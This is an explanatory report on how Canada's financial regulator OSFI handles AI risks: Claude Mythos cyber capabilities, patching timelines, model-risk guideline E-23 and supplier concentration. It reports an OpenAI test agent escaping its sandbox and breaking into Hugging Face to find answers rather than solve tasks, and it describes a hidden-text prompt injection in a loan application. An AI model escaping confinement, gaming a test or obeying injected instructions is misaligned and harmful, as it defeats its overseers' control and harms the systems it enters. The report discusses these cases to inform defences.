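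AI companies' borrowing and rising bond yields can make each other worse. AI companies compete with governments for investors' money, which pushes yields up a little. Higher yields reduce what investors will pay for distant profits. For example, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only $56 at 6%. Shares whose value depends on profits far in the future therefore fall the most.

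Lenders can also lose money if AI succeeds. The Bank of Canada reported that fears of AI replacing some software companies' products had already driven down those companies' share prices and caused stress among private credit funds that lend to them. A bank with loans to both data centres and software companies is therefore less diversified than it looks, because news about AI could hurt either group.

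The size of Canadian banks' exposure to the AI financing boom is unclear. Neither OSFI's April outlook nor the Bank of Canada's May report gave a total for bank lending to AI companies and data centres. Any such total would also leave out indirect exposure, such as a loan to a private credit fund that lends to a data centre. According to *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks* (Chouiekh, 2026), the boom was among the main topics when the six largest banks discussed their fourth-quarter results with investors, and the banks hope to profit from it but must also manage the lending risks.

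OSFI links AI investment to financial risk only in its brief April remark that doubts about debt-funded AI spending had unsettled markets. It added that Canadian institutions had continued to raise money without difficulty. The IMF wants regulators to consider capital requirements and concentration limits for banks' exposure to AI and private credit. OSFI announced no such measure for AI lending in April, though the data it collects on individual corporate loans could help it decide whether Canada needs one.

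## The April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos and cyberattacks

In April 2026, OSFI warned banks and insurers that AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview were leaving them less time to fix flaws in their software. Outsiders can check this warning more easily than most of OSFI's statements about AI, because OSFI named a model and described how it could lead to harm, and independent researchers have since tested that model.

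### From Anthropic's announcement to OSFI's email

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and decided not to release it to the public. The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) reports that the company said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CP24's *Canada's major banks, regulators discuss risk posed by new AI model* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that relatively simple prompts were enough to find such flaws.

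Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing. These organizations use the model to search their own products for flaws, so they can fix the flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. The first participants included large technology companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase. All 11 partners Anthropic named at the start were American, according to Wealth Professional's *Canadian regulators weigh ‘whole of government’ fix for mythos AI risk*.

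That week, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Canadian authorities and banks met on April 10 through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a partnership that the Bank of Canada leads. Its members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the federal finance department and OSFI. A person familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that attendees shared information and did not discuss any active or imminent attack. Governor Tiff Macklem said later in April that the group had already met twice about Mythos.

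OSFI said at the time of the first meeting that it did not plan to change its guidelines in the short term. On April 29, it emailed advice based on existing guidance to the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks and insurers. OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to a Reuters report that GDN Online reprinted.

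OSFI's public bulletin on frontier AI is dated April 2026, without a day. *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, from the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, dates OSFI's frontier AI guidance to May and gives it the number ITSAP.10.050. But that number belongs to a separate advisory from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which OSFI lists among the bulletin's related links. OSFI's own date is the better evidence. OSFI's April 29 email also referred to "this bulletin" and used much of the same wording, so OSFI probably sent institutions the bulletin, or a version of it, that day.

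The email became public in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. OSFI had redacted parts of it, and Stanciuc wrote that this left its recommendations partly hidden. If the email did contain the bulletin, the redactions conceal little, because anyone can read the bulletin online. OSFI told Reuters that its approach was "technology-neutral" and focused on how institutions manage the risks of using AI. On July 13, after receiving Reuters' questions, OSFI also posted its bulletin on generative and agentic AI.

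### Fast attacks and slow patching

When a flaw in a bank's software becomes known, attackers try to work out how to exploit it while the bank tries to install a fix (a patch). The bank often has to wait for the software's maker to write the patch. It then has to find the affected systems, test the patch, approve the change and schedule a time to take the systems offline.

OSFI requires some of this caution. In guideline B-13, *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (2022), OSFI expects institutions to test patches before installing them and to prevent any employee from writing, approving and releasing a change alone. A faulty patch can shut down a payment system just as an attacker can. AI may help attackers work faster, but a bank that hasn't changed its procedures still takes as long to patch its systems as it did before.

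Suppose a bank needs 30 days to install a patch after a flaw becomes known. If attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days, nearly three times as long, even though it still installs the patch in 30 days.

Halving the patching time to 15 days would still leave the bank exposed for 14 days, compared with 10 before AI. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to patch within 11 days. A bank that patches in 20 days would go from no exposure to 19 days.

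AI may also increase the number of flaws the bank has to patch. If the number of serious flaws rises from 10 a month to 20, the bank's total exposure rises from 100 flaw-days (10 flaws for 10 days each) to 580 (20 flaws for 29 days each).

The example leaves out zero-days, which are flaws that attackers discover before the software's maker does. A bank is exposed to these before a patch exists. But exposure does not mean that anyone will attack, or that an attacker who gets in will reach anything valuable.

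In June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that frontier AI had cut the time defenders have to respond "in some cases from days or weeks to hours". *When machines attack*, a September paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, says the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had fallen from weeks to minutes (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). One day is therefore plausible for some serious flaws, though probably too short for the average one.

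Organizations were already falling behind on fixing software flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos. The BIS paper cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused login details. These figures cover many industries, and banks may patch faster than most.

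### What OSFI advised

OSFI's frontier AI bulletin suggests 17 measures in four groups. It links each group to principles in guidelines B-13, E-21 (operational resilience) or B-10 (suppliers).

| Aim | Measures that institutions can consider | Principles behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Tell the board and senior management promptly how faster threats affect the institution's defences; add AI to existing assessments of cyber, supplier and model risk; set out who is accountable for AI, who can use it and what it may do on its own | B-13, 1 and 2: responsible senior officers and a technology plan that keeps up with threats; E-21, 1: proper governance of operational risk and resilience |
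| Identifying flaws and defending against attacks | Test and install patches faster and more often; keep an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations; use login methods that resist phishing, and verify internal messages cryptographically; restrict access and divide networks when a patch has to wait | B-13, 5, 9, 14 and 15: inventories, timely patching, finding weaknesses and layers of preventive controls |
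| Detection and response | Use AI to detect, rank and respond to threats; connect it to existing security monitoring; test defences against AI-enabled attacks; keep people overseeing high-impact decisions; prepare for faster and more disruptive incidents | B-13, 16 and 17: continuous detection, and the ability to contain and recover from incidents |
| Resilience | Simplify the procedures for changing and testing systems; verify every request for access; divide systems so that a failure or break-in cannot spread; test backups and recovery realistically; check that suppliers can cope with faster patching | E-21, 6: knowing what critical operations depend on; B-10, 9: suppliers' ability to operate through disruptions |

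The measures are optional, as in any OSFI bulletin, but supervisors hold institutions to the principles in the last column.

Several of the measures assume that some attackers will get in. If a bank can't patch an old document-scanning system for a month, and that system shares a network with customer accounts, one flaw could expose both. Separating the two and checking every request for access may limit an intruder to the scanned documents. Under E-21, OSFI's *Operational Risk Management and Resilience* (2024), the bank should already have mapped which systems its critical operations depend on, so it should know which ones to separate first.

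The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advisory, which OSFI recommends in its bulletin, tells organizations to patch faster by spending less time testing patches and scheduling more periods when systems are offline. But less testing will let more faulty patches through, and OSFI acknowledged that frequent updates can cause outages and instability. A bank will have to accept some risk of breaking its own systems to reduce the risk of an attack. It can limit the damage by patching the systems most exposed to the internet first and making sure it can quickly undo a bad patch.

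Under B-13, OSFI expects institutions to patch at the earliest opportunity, in proportion to the risk and within timelines they set themselves. A bank that set a 30-day limit for serious flaws in 2022 might still be meeting its own standard. But as attacks speed up, a supervisor could reasonably conclude that 30 days is no longer proportionate to the risk, so OSFI can demand faster patching without amending the guideline.

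One of the Mythos abilities that OSFI singled out is chaining, or combining several flaws that may each look minor into a serious attack. OSFI had already told institutions in B-13 to consider the combined effect of flaws "irrespective of risk level". A bank that fixed only its most severe flaws was therefore falling short of the guideline before Mythos existed, though it now has more reason to worry about the less severe ones.

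### Whether Mythos was a real advance

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build a working exploit for it. Researchers have found stronger evidence that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks after Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

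One of these tests, ExploitGym, measures how many of 898 real flaws a model can exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 with 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with 15. The test's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so Mythos Preview's success rate on those was about 25% to 29%.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

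Mythos Preview was much less useful for curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgment about which flaws matter.

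These doubts barely weaken OSFI's argument about time. In the patching example, the increase from 10 to 29 days of exposure depends on how fast attackers can exploit a known flaw, which is close to the ability that ExploitGym tests. Better discovery would mainly give banks more flaws to patch. Still, a high success rate in a test is only indirect evidence about speed, since it does not measure how many days pass before criminals attack real banks.

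Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet OpenAI released it to the public without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The lack of a catastrophe in the first weeks is reassuring, but criminals may need longer to learn to use a new tool.

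### Simulated and real attacks

The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models could carry out a whole attack, from first access to stolen data. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up at a time when AI's cyber abilities were already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. A human expert would probably need 14 to 20 hours to do the same. The model also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a harder attack on a simulated power plant.

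But nobody was defending these networks, as Crisanto and colleagues note. The simulations also lacked realistic alarms and had fewer systems and users than a real company. The institute concluded that the models could attack small, weakly defended networks once they had gained access. Large banks have security staff monitoring their networks around the clock, so the results are more worrying for a small institution or a neglected supplier.

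The BIS paper also describes how one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took data relating to up to 195 million people, using AI for much of the technical work. The attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, which were commercially available before Mythos Preview, so criminals didn't need the newest model to do serious harm. But standard measures such as patching and dividing networks could have stopped many of the methods used, which supports OSFI's decision to rely on familiar defences.

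In July, an AI agent attacked real systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing the agent on ExploitGym with its normal safeguards relaxed. The agent escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Hugging Face reported that the agent gained limited access to its internal data. OpenAI had given the agent far more freedom and computing power than a typical customer has, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they will attack banks.

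Crisanto and colleagues concluded that frontier AI means institutions must apply established security practices faster and more intensively, but that the basic practices stay the same. This conclusion is close to OSFI's position and fits the evidence that weak login protection and known, unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. AI therefore adds the most risk at institutions that were already neglecting login protection and patching.

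Restricting access to Mythos Preview could only give defenders some time. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. Counting from April, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The gap may be longer for Mythos Preview, because it was ahead of the trend. In the institute's tests, open models still got stuck at step 11 of the 32-step attack.

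### The same models as a defence

Some companies have already used frontier models to find flaws in their own systems. Cloudflare, an internet services company, reportedly used Mythos Preview to find about 2,000 bugs in its software, about 400 of them serious. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. AI can also help during an attack: Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 events from the July break-in within hours, work that would normally take days.

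Defenders have some advantages. A bank can have a model search the full code of its own software for flaws before customers start using it, while an outside attacker often has to work without the code. In the patching example, if AI helped the bank find affected systems and test patches fast enough to finish in 5 days, its exposure to a one-day attack would fall to 4 days, less than the 10 days it faced before AI.

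But flaws still have to be patched once they are found, and Anthropic reported in the spring that more than 99% of those Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Banks also use a lot of software they did not write and cannot repair themselves. Defenders may find more flaws than anyone can fix, at least for a while, and old systems that no longer receive patches will remain a problem however good the models become.

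OSFI warned that institutions that don't use AI for defence could face a widening gap in capability. Canadian banks seem to agree. Bruce Ross, who leads Royal Bank of Canada's AI group, told Reuters in June that the industry was building its "own AI defences". The Canadian Bankers Association said banks had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and were complying with OSFI's requirements. Outsiders can't tell from either statement how much faster the banks can now patch their systems.

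Reuters could not establish which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were already testing it in April, according to The Star. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, including Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security takes part. Canadian banks without access still benefit when participants repair widely used software, but they do not have their own code searched.

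## Rules for the AI that banks and insurers use themselves

A bank's own AI can cost it money even without an attack, for example by approving loans that borrowers can't repay. OSFI addresses this risk mainly in two documents. It suggests ways to control generative and agentic AI in its July 2026 bulletin, and it sets expectations for managing model risk in Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong, misused or poorly understood.

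### How Canadian institutions use AI

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 40.4% of finance and insurance businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before its spring survey, about twice the share among all businesses. The finance and insurance share was 30.6% a year earlier and 10.9% in the 2024 edition. A small insurance brokerage counts as much as a national bank in these figures, so they probably understate how common AI is at the institutions OSFI regulates.

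About half of federally regulated institutions used AI in 2023, up from 30% in 2019, according to *OSFI and FCAC report on AI use and risk*, the law firm Blakes' summary of the *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*. OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) took those figures from a voluntary questionnaire, which institutions interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey highlights 2026* (2026) reports on a February and March survey of 54 senior risk experts at banks, pension funds, investment funds and other financial organizations. Nearly all said their organization used AI, but most described the use as limited or moderate. They most often used it to gather and analyse information and to support internal operations, such as extracting data from financial documents. Respondents used AI to finish existing tasks faster, and didn't leave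 critical decisions entirely to it.

Insurers may have gone further. In a KPMG survey covered in Insurance Business' *Canadian financial services steps up GenAI adoption*, about 30% of them reported "advanced" adoption of generative AI, meaning they had built it into their core work. The insurers rated themselves, and KPMG sells AI consulting.

By December, the largest banks were using more AI in customer service and lending, according to The Canadian Press' *Big Five banks leaning into AI while reporting higher Q4 profits* (2026). TD was expanding its use in lending to simplify applications, automate document review and speed up decisions. BMO was using agentic AI to help serve credit card customers, and RBC planned "agentic personal advisers" that would anticipate clients' needs. None of the banks said it let AI approve loans without a person, but TD's plans leave fewer steps for people.

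### The July 2026 bulletin

OSFI is concerned that generative AI can produce false statements that look reliable, and can leak confidential data through prompts, outputs and logs. Agents add to the danger because they act on what the model produces. If a model misreads a customer's income of $40,000 as $400,000, an analyst who reads its summary might notice the error, but an agent might raise the customer's credit limit straight away.

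OSFI suggests that institutions treat AI output as one input to a decision, make a person accountable for any decision with a large impact, and be able to document how the AI contributed. It warns that senior managers who don't understand AI may rely too much on a supplier's assessment of its own product.

The advice on access resembles how a bank would treat a new employee. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the bank can trace its actions, and permission to do only what its job requires. Its passwords and other credentials should expire quickly, and it should be able to use only tools on an approved list. OSFI is also worried about agents that use several tools in sequence. An agent that can read customer records and send emails could leak the records by email, even if the bank had good reasons to grant each permission.

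The table links the bulletin's suggestions to the principles behind them.

| Subject | Measures that institutions can consider | Principles behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Teach senior managers about AI; name an owner for each stage of a system's life; limit what it can do on its own; decide in advance which problems go to management | B-13, 1 to 3: accountable officers, a technology plan and a risk framework |
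| Data and human oversight | Use approved data sources; keep sensitive data out of public AI tools; monitor prompts and outputs; keep people accountable for high-impact decisions | B-13, 3, 4, 5, 14 and 15: the risk framework, system design, inventories, finding weaknesses and layers of controls |
| Software and testing | Check AI-written code before release; manage models, data and agents as technology assets; test under normal, stressed and unusual conditions | B-13, 6 to 9: well-run projects, secure development, controlled changes and patching |
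| Access rights | Give agents separate identities, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials; require approval for high-impact actions; log and review what agents do | B-13, 5, 8 and 14 to 16: inventories, controlled changes, prevention and detection |
| Cyber defence | Test whether attackers can misuse the AI; connect it to security monitoring; rehearse the response to AI incidents | B-13, 14 to 17: identifying, preventing, detecting and responding to attacks |
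| Resilience and suppliers | Map which critical operations depend on AI; rehearse outages; keep manual fallbacks; check whether another supplier could take over; require suppliers to disclose their own use of AI | E-21; B-13, 11 to 13: service standards and disaster recovery; B-10, outcomes 2 to 4: assessing, managing and monitoring supplier risk |

The bulletin has no separate measure on shutting down an AI system. The closest measures are the limits on autonomy, the ability to block access or isolate a system during an incident, and the manual fallbacks. Together these amount to a shutdown plan if the institution can still do the work by hand. That may be a weak point, since respondents to the Bank of Canada survey mentioned a lack of robust backup plans for AI failures.

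Employees can also undermine the data controls by pasting customer information into an AI service they use at home. McCarthy Tétrault warned that popular consumer services often have weaker protections than business versions and may train on what users type unless they opt out.

### Guideline E-23 and what counts as a model

OSFI published the final Guideline E-23 on September 11, 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management*. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions such as banks. The new one also covers insurers and the branches of foreign institutions. OSFI had intended to include federal pension plans but decided against it.

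OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as any application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. A model has three parts, which take in data, find relationships in the data and present the result. An insurer's spreadsheet for estimating flood claims would fit this definition, and so would a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

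The industry told OSFI that the definition was too broad. In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad". Some firms had asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as having ChatGPT summarize documents. OSFI gave no blanket exclusion and left institutions to judge the risk of each use. This makes sense because the risk depends on what a model is used for. A model that is harmless when it summarizes staff meetings could lead an insurer to refuse a valid disability claim if it summarizes medical evidence badly.

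Institutions should regularly search the whole organization for models, including those they buy. For each one, they should record at least six facts: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model came from inside or outside the institution. If the model's risk is more than negligible, they should also list it in a central inventory with 11 more facts, including its version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date.

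### Risk ratings and independent review

The risk rating determines how much work an institution has to do on a model. It should reflect the model's complexity and autonomy, the size of the business it affects, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. A higher rating means more frequent and thorough reviews, more documentation, closer monitoring and approval by someone more senior.

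OSFI expects institutions to base the rating on the risk before any controls are applied. Otherwise, a bank could use its controls to justify a low rating, then use that rating to justify weaker controls.

The expectations cover a model's whole life. Before building a model, its owner should explain what it is for and why the bank needs it. Developers should use data that represents the people or businesses the model will assess, and document their assumptions and tests. Employees or outside experts who didn't develop the model then check whether its method is sound and whether the model works as intended.

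The person or committee that approves the model can accept known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them. After approval, the bank tests the model in the systems where it will run and monitors it once it is in use. A change to the model, a significant change in its data or a breach of its performance limits should lead to another review. The bank should keep a retired model for a time as a fallback or a benchmark for its successor.

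### Models that change or cannot be fully explained

Some AI models keep learning from new data, so the version in use may differ from the one reviewers approved. Firms asked how they could get approval for changes to such models. OSFI answered that each institution should set its own criteria for deciding when such a model has materially changed.

For example, a bank might retrain its fraud detection model every night and then run it on the same 10,000 past payments. It could count the change as material if more than 100 decisions (1%) differ from those of the last approved version. The bank has to compare against the approved version because small nightly changes can add up. If 0.2% of decisions changed each night, a comparison with the previous night's version would never reach the limit, but after 30 nights up to 6% of decisions could differ from the approved version.

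OSFI doesn't forbid "black box" models, whose reasoning people can't fully follow. It expects a model's owner to decide how much explanation the model's purpose requires and to consider other controls when that much isn't possible. More explanation is needed when a model has more autonomy or a greater effect on customers. A model that flags suspicious payments for an employee to check needs less explanation than one that rejects applications for life insurance.

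Human approval is an alternative control, but it works poorly if the person cannot judge the model's answer. An underwriter who sees only the word "refuse" will probably either agree every time or redo the whole assessment. A bank can make better use of the underwriter's time by showing which documents and figures the model used, or by comparing the model's answer with a simpler model's.

### An agent that approves small-business loans

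Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to assess small-business loans. The agent uses a purchased language model to read each applicant's accounts and tax returns. It passes the figures to the bank's own credit model, which estimates the chance of default. If the chance is below 3% and the loan is at most $50,000, the agent approves the loan itself. A loan officer decides all other cases, including every refusal. Neither OSFI document sets such thresholds, so the bank would have to choose and defend them.

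Under E-23, the bank would list both models in its inventory and note that the credit model depends on the language model. For each, it would record the owner, approver, reviewer, approved use and any gaps, such as a lack of testing on farms. The agent's rating should probably be high, because it acts alone and its decisions matter to customers. Even $50,000, a trivial sum for the bank, could decide whether a bakery survives. To follow the bulletin, the bank would also log the documents, figures and model versions behind each decision, so that it could reconstruct the decision if someone complained.

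Independent reviewers could then test the agent on 5,000 past applications. If the agent approved people whom loan officers had turned down, the reviewers couldn't tell whether those people would have repaid, because the bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted. The reviewers could therefore let the agent work alongside loan officers for several months, without authority to approve anything, and study the cases where the agent and the officers disagree.

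Banks and insurers should also check for bias. If businesses owned by recent immigrants were approved less often than others with equally good finances, the bank would need to find out which data caused the gap. They should test the AI on unusual applications, such as one from a company with no revenue yet or one with a blurred scan of a tax return. They should also test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in ordinary material. An applicant could write "approve this loan" in white letters on a white page, which a loan officer wouldn't see but the language model might follow.

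Even a well-tested agent needs firm limits. The bank might let it read application files and credit reports and record a decision, but not change a customer's account details or its own lending limit. A separate program could cap the agent's approvals at $2 million a day. If a gang with convincing fake accounts then applied for 200 loans of $50,000 in one night, the bank could lose at most $2 million before staff arrived in the morning, instead of $10 million.

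Monitoring is harder because bad loans take time to default. Suppose the agent approves 1,000 loans a month, averaging $30,000, and the bank loses 60% of the amount when a borrower defaults. If 2% default, each month's loans cost the bank $360,000. If the agent starts misreading accounts and the default rate doubles to 4%, that monthly loss rises to $720,000. A bank that waited a year to count defaults would lose an extra $4.3 million on the loans made in the meantime.

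Missed first payments would give an earlier warning. If the bank normally expects 10 missed first payments among 1,000 new loans, it could order a review whenever there are 18 or more. Chance alone would produce a false alarm only about once every six years if borrowers miss payments independently. A recession would break that assumption and could trigger the alarm without any fault in the agent. The review would still be useful, because a model built on data from good years may underestimate defaults in bad ones.

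Under E-23, an update to the language model should prompt a review, so the bank would rerun its tests before letting the new version approve loans. If the supplier installs updates without notice, the bank might have to stop the agent from approving loans until the tests are finished.

The bank could stop the agent by refusing to renew its credentials. If they last 15 minutes, the agent loses access within that time. But someone must then assess the applications. A thousand approvals a month is about 50 each working day, so if a loan officer can assess five a day, the bank needs at least 10 trained officers. If it has cut those jobs to save money, it doesn't have the staff to replace the agent.

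### Air Canada's chatbot and reputational risk

OSFI's definition of model risk in E-23 includes damage to an institution's reputation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows how an ordinary chatbot error can cause such damage. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay him the difference.

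Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt and that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded him about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

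The amount was trivial for an airline, but news organizations around the world covered the case. Air Canada probably hurt itself more by trying to avoid responsibility for the chatbot than by the original mistake, which it could have settled cheaply. The decision doesn't bind the courts and didn't involve a bank, but customers would probably have little sympathy for a bank that blamed its AI for a wrong answer about mortgage penalties.

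A chatbot can also repeat an error far more often than one employee could. If a bank's chatbot made a $650 mistake with 10,000 customers, compensation would cost $6.5 million. The bank would have to find everyone who got the wrong answer, which it could do only if it had kept records of the conversations.

Customers may be less forgiving when the decision is important. In TD's 2026 survey, 53% of Canadians were comfortable with financial institutions using AI to calculate credit scores, but they still preferred human advice when the stakes were high (Recamara, *Canadians embrace AI for routine finances but want humans for big decisions*). This is another reason for the bank in the loan example to have an officer decide every refusal, since rejected applicants are the most likely to ask who made the decision and why.

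### Do the rules slow adoption?

Banks can also lose by adopting AI too slowly, according to participants in the Financial Industry Forum on AI (FIFAI), a series of workshops sponsored by OSFI, the Global Risk Institute and other public bodies. One participant quoted in *FIFAI II*, OSFI's final report on the latest workshops, said, "The biggest risk is not doing enough." The report warned that institutions may hesitate to invest if they are unsure what regulators require now or will require later, but also that adopting AI too quickly could harm customers and operations. It reflects participants' views and is not OSFI guidance.

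Surveys suggest that other obstacles matter more than regulation. In the Bank of Canada survey, 58% of respondents cited difficulty fitting AI into existing systems, 56% a shortage of skills, 33% data security and privacy, and 31% cost. Stephanie Hazlewood, a senior director at RBC, likewise said that security concerns and the cost of large-scale use had deterred banks, according to The Canadian Press' *AI finance is here, but scaling hurdles abound* (2026).

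But the rules contribute to some of these obstacles. A few survey respondents counted governance, validation and oversight among the high costs of AI. An institution that must find independent reviewers will also feel the skills shortage more. The survey took place before the July bulletin and more than a year before E-23 takes effect, so it can't show how much either will slow adoption.

OSFI's main answer is proportionality, so it expects less of a small institution with simple models than of a large bank, and less of a model that summarizes meetings than of one used for loan decisions. When firms said that reviewing hundreds of models would be onerous, OSFI replied that each model's risk rating should determine how often and how thoroughly they review it. OSFI also gave firms more time to prepare. The draft allowed 12 months, and firms asked for three years. They got almost 20 months from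 the final version, or nearly three and a half years from the draft.

Proportionality helps less with purchased models. OSFI expects the most documentation and testing for the riskiest models, but a supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works or what data it was trained on. Firms asked OSFI to lower its expectations for developing purchased models and put more weight on reviewing them. They also asked for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after installing them. OSFI refused both requests and said each institution was responsible for getting adequate documentation from its suppliers.

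An institution can, however, adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses of a model before validation is complete. It should also have controls to check whether a supplier's product gives appropriate answers, which it can do without seeing inside the model. In the loan example, the bank could give the language model 1,000 tax returns that employees have already read and count the errors. This would show how often the model makes mistakes on similar documents, though not why it makes them.

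A bank can meet OSFI's expectations for many purchased models by testing their results and restricting their use. That isn't enough for high-stakes decisions that require an explanation, because outside tests can't supply one. A large bank can press its suppliers for more information, and Chouiekh says RBC is already stepping up audits of its service providers. A small lender has much less bargaining power and may have to limit the same product to low-risk work or do without it.

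## Dependence on a few AI and cloud suppliers

A bank that has tested a purchased AI model thoroughly can still lose it if the supplier goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or withdraws the model. According to OSFI, AI makes this third-party risk worse. In its July bulletin, it said that AI systems rely heavily on outside models, data and software connections. In its April bulletin, it said that institutions depend on the same technology companies, so criminals who use frontier AI to break into one supplier can harm many institutions. It added that suppliers might struggle to keep services running while they repair a constant stream of newly found flaws.

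### How few suppliers there are

Three US companies receive about 85% of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026). Another three account for about 88% of businesses' use of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, although RBC does not say whether that figure is for Canada or the world. Nvidia has 80% to 90% of the market for advanced AI chips.

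OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline* (B-10) describes two forms of concentration risk. A bank may rely too much on one supplier or region for many of its activities, or many institutions may rely on the same supplier. A bank can fix its own overreliance by spreading its work across more suppliers or regions. It has much more trouble judging the risk to the whole system, because it doesn't know which suppliers its competitors use. OSFI's *Third-party Risk Management guideline* consultation summary reports that some firms raised this difficulty. The final guideline asks institutions to assess system-wide concentration "to the greatest extent possible". OSFI is better placed to do this, since it collects data on suppliers from many institutions.

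### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for detecting cyberattacks. The software runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed entire computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and systems also failed at hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers one at a time.

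In its final report on the FIFAI workshops, OSFI cites an estimate that the outage cost the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The worldwide cost was higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller businesses and companies outside the United States, including Canadian banks.

The CrowdStrike outage involved neither AI nor an attacker. Although it affected relatively few computers, it caused so much disruption because large organizations had installed the same product on essential machines. A bank with two cloud suppliers could have lost its systems at both if those systems ran CrowdStrike's software.

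Even customers who deliberately stayed one version behind on the main software had little protection, because the faulty file was a different kind of update. It contained information for recognizing new threats and reached them automatically. Security companies send out such files quickly because attackers move quickly, so AI-assisted attacks give them the same reason to cut testing that banks have when installing patches.

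### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Canada seemed well placed to benefit, because its government had confirmed a week earlier that it was part of the program, according to iPhone in Canada's *Canada Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Early Claude Mythos AI Access* (2026).

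Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

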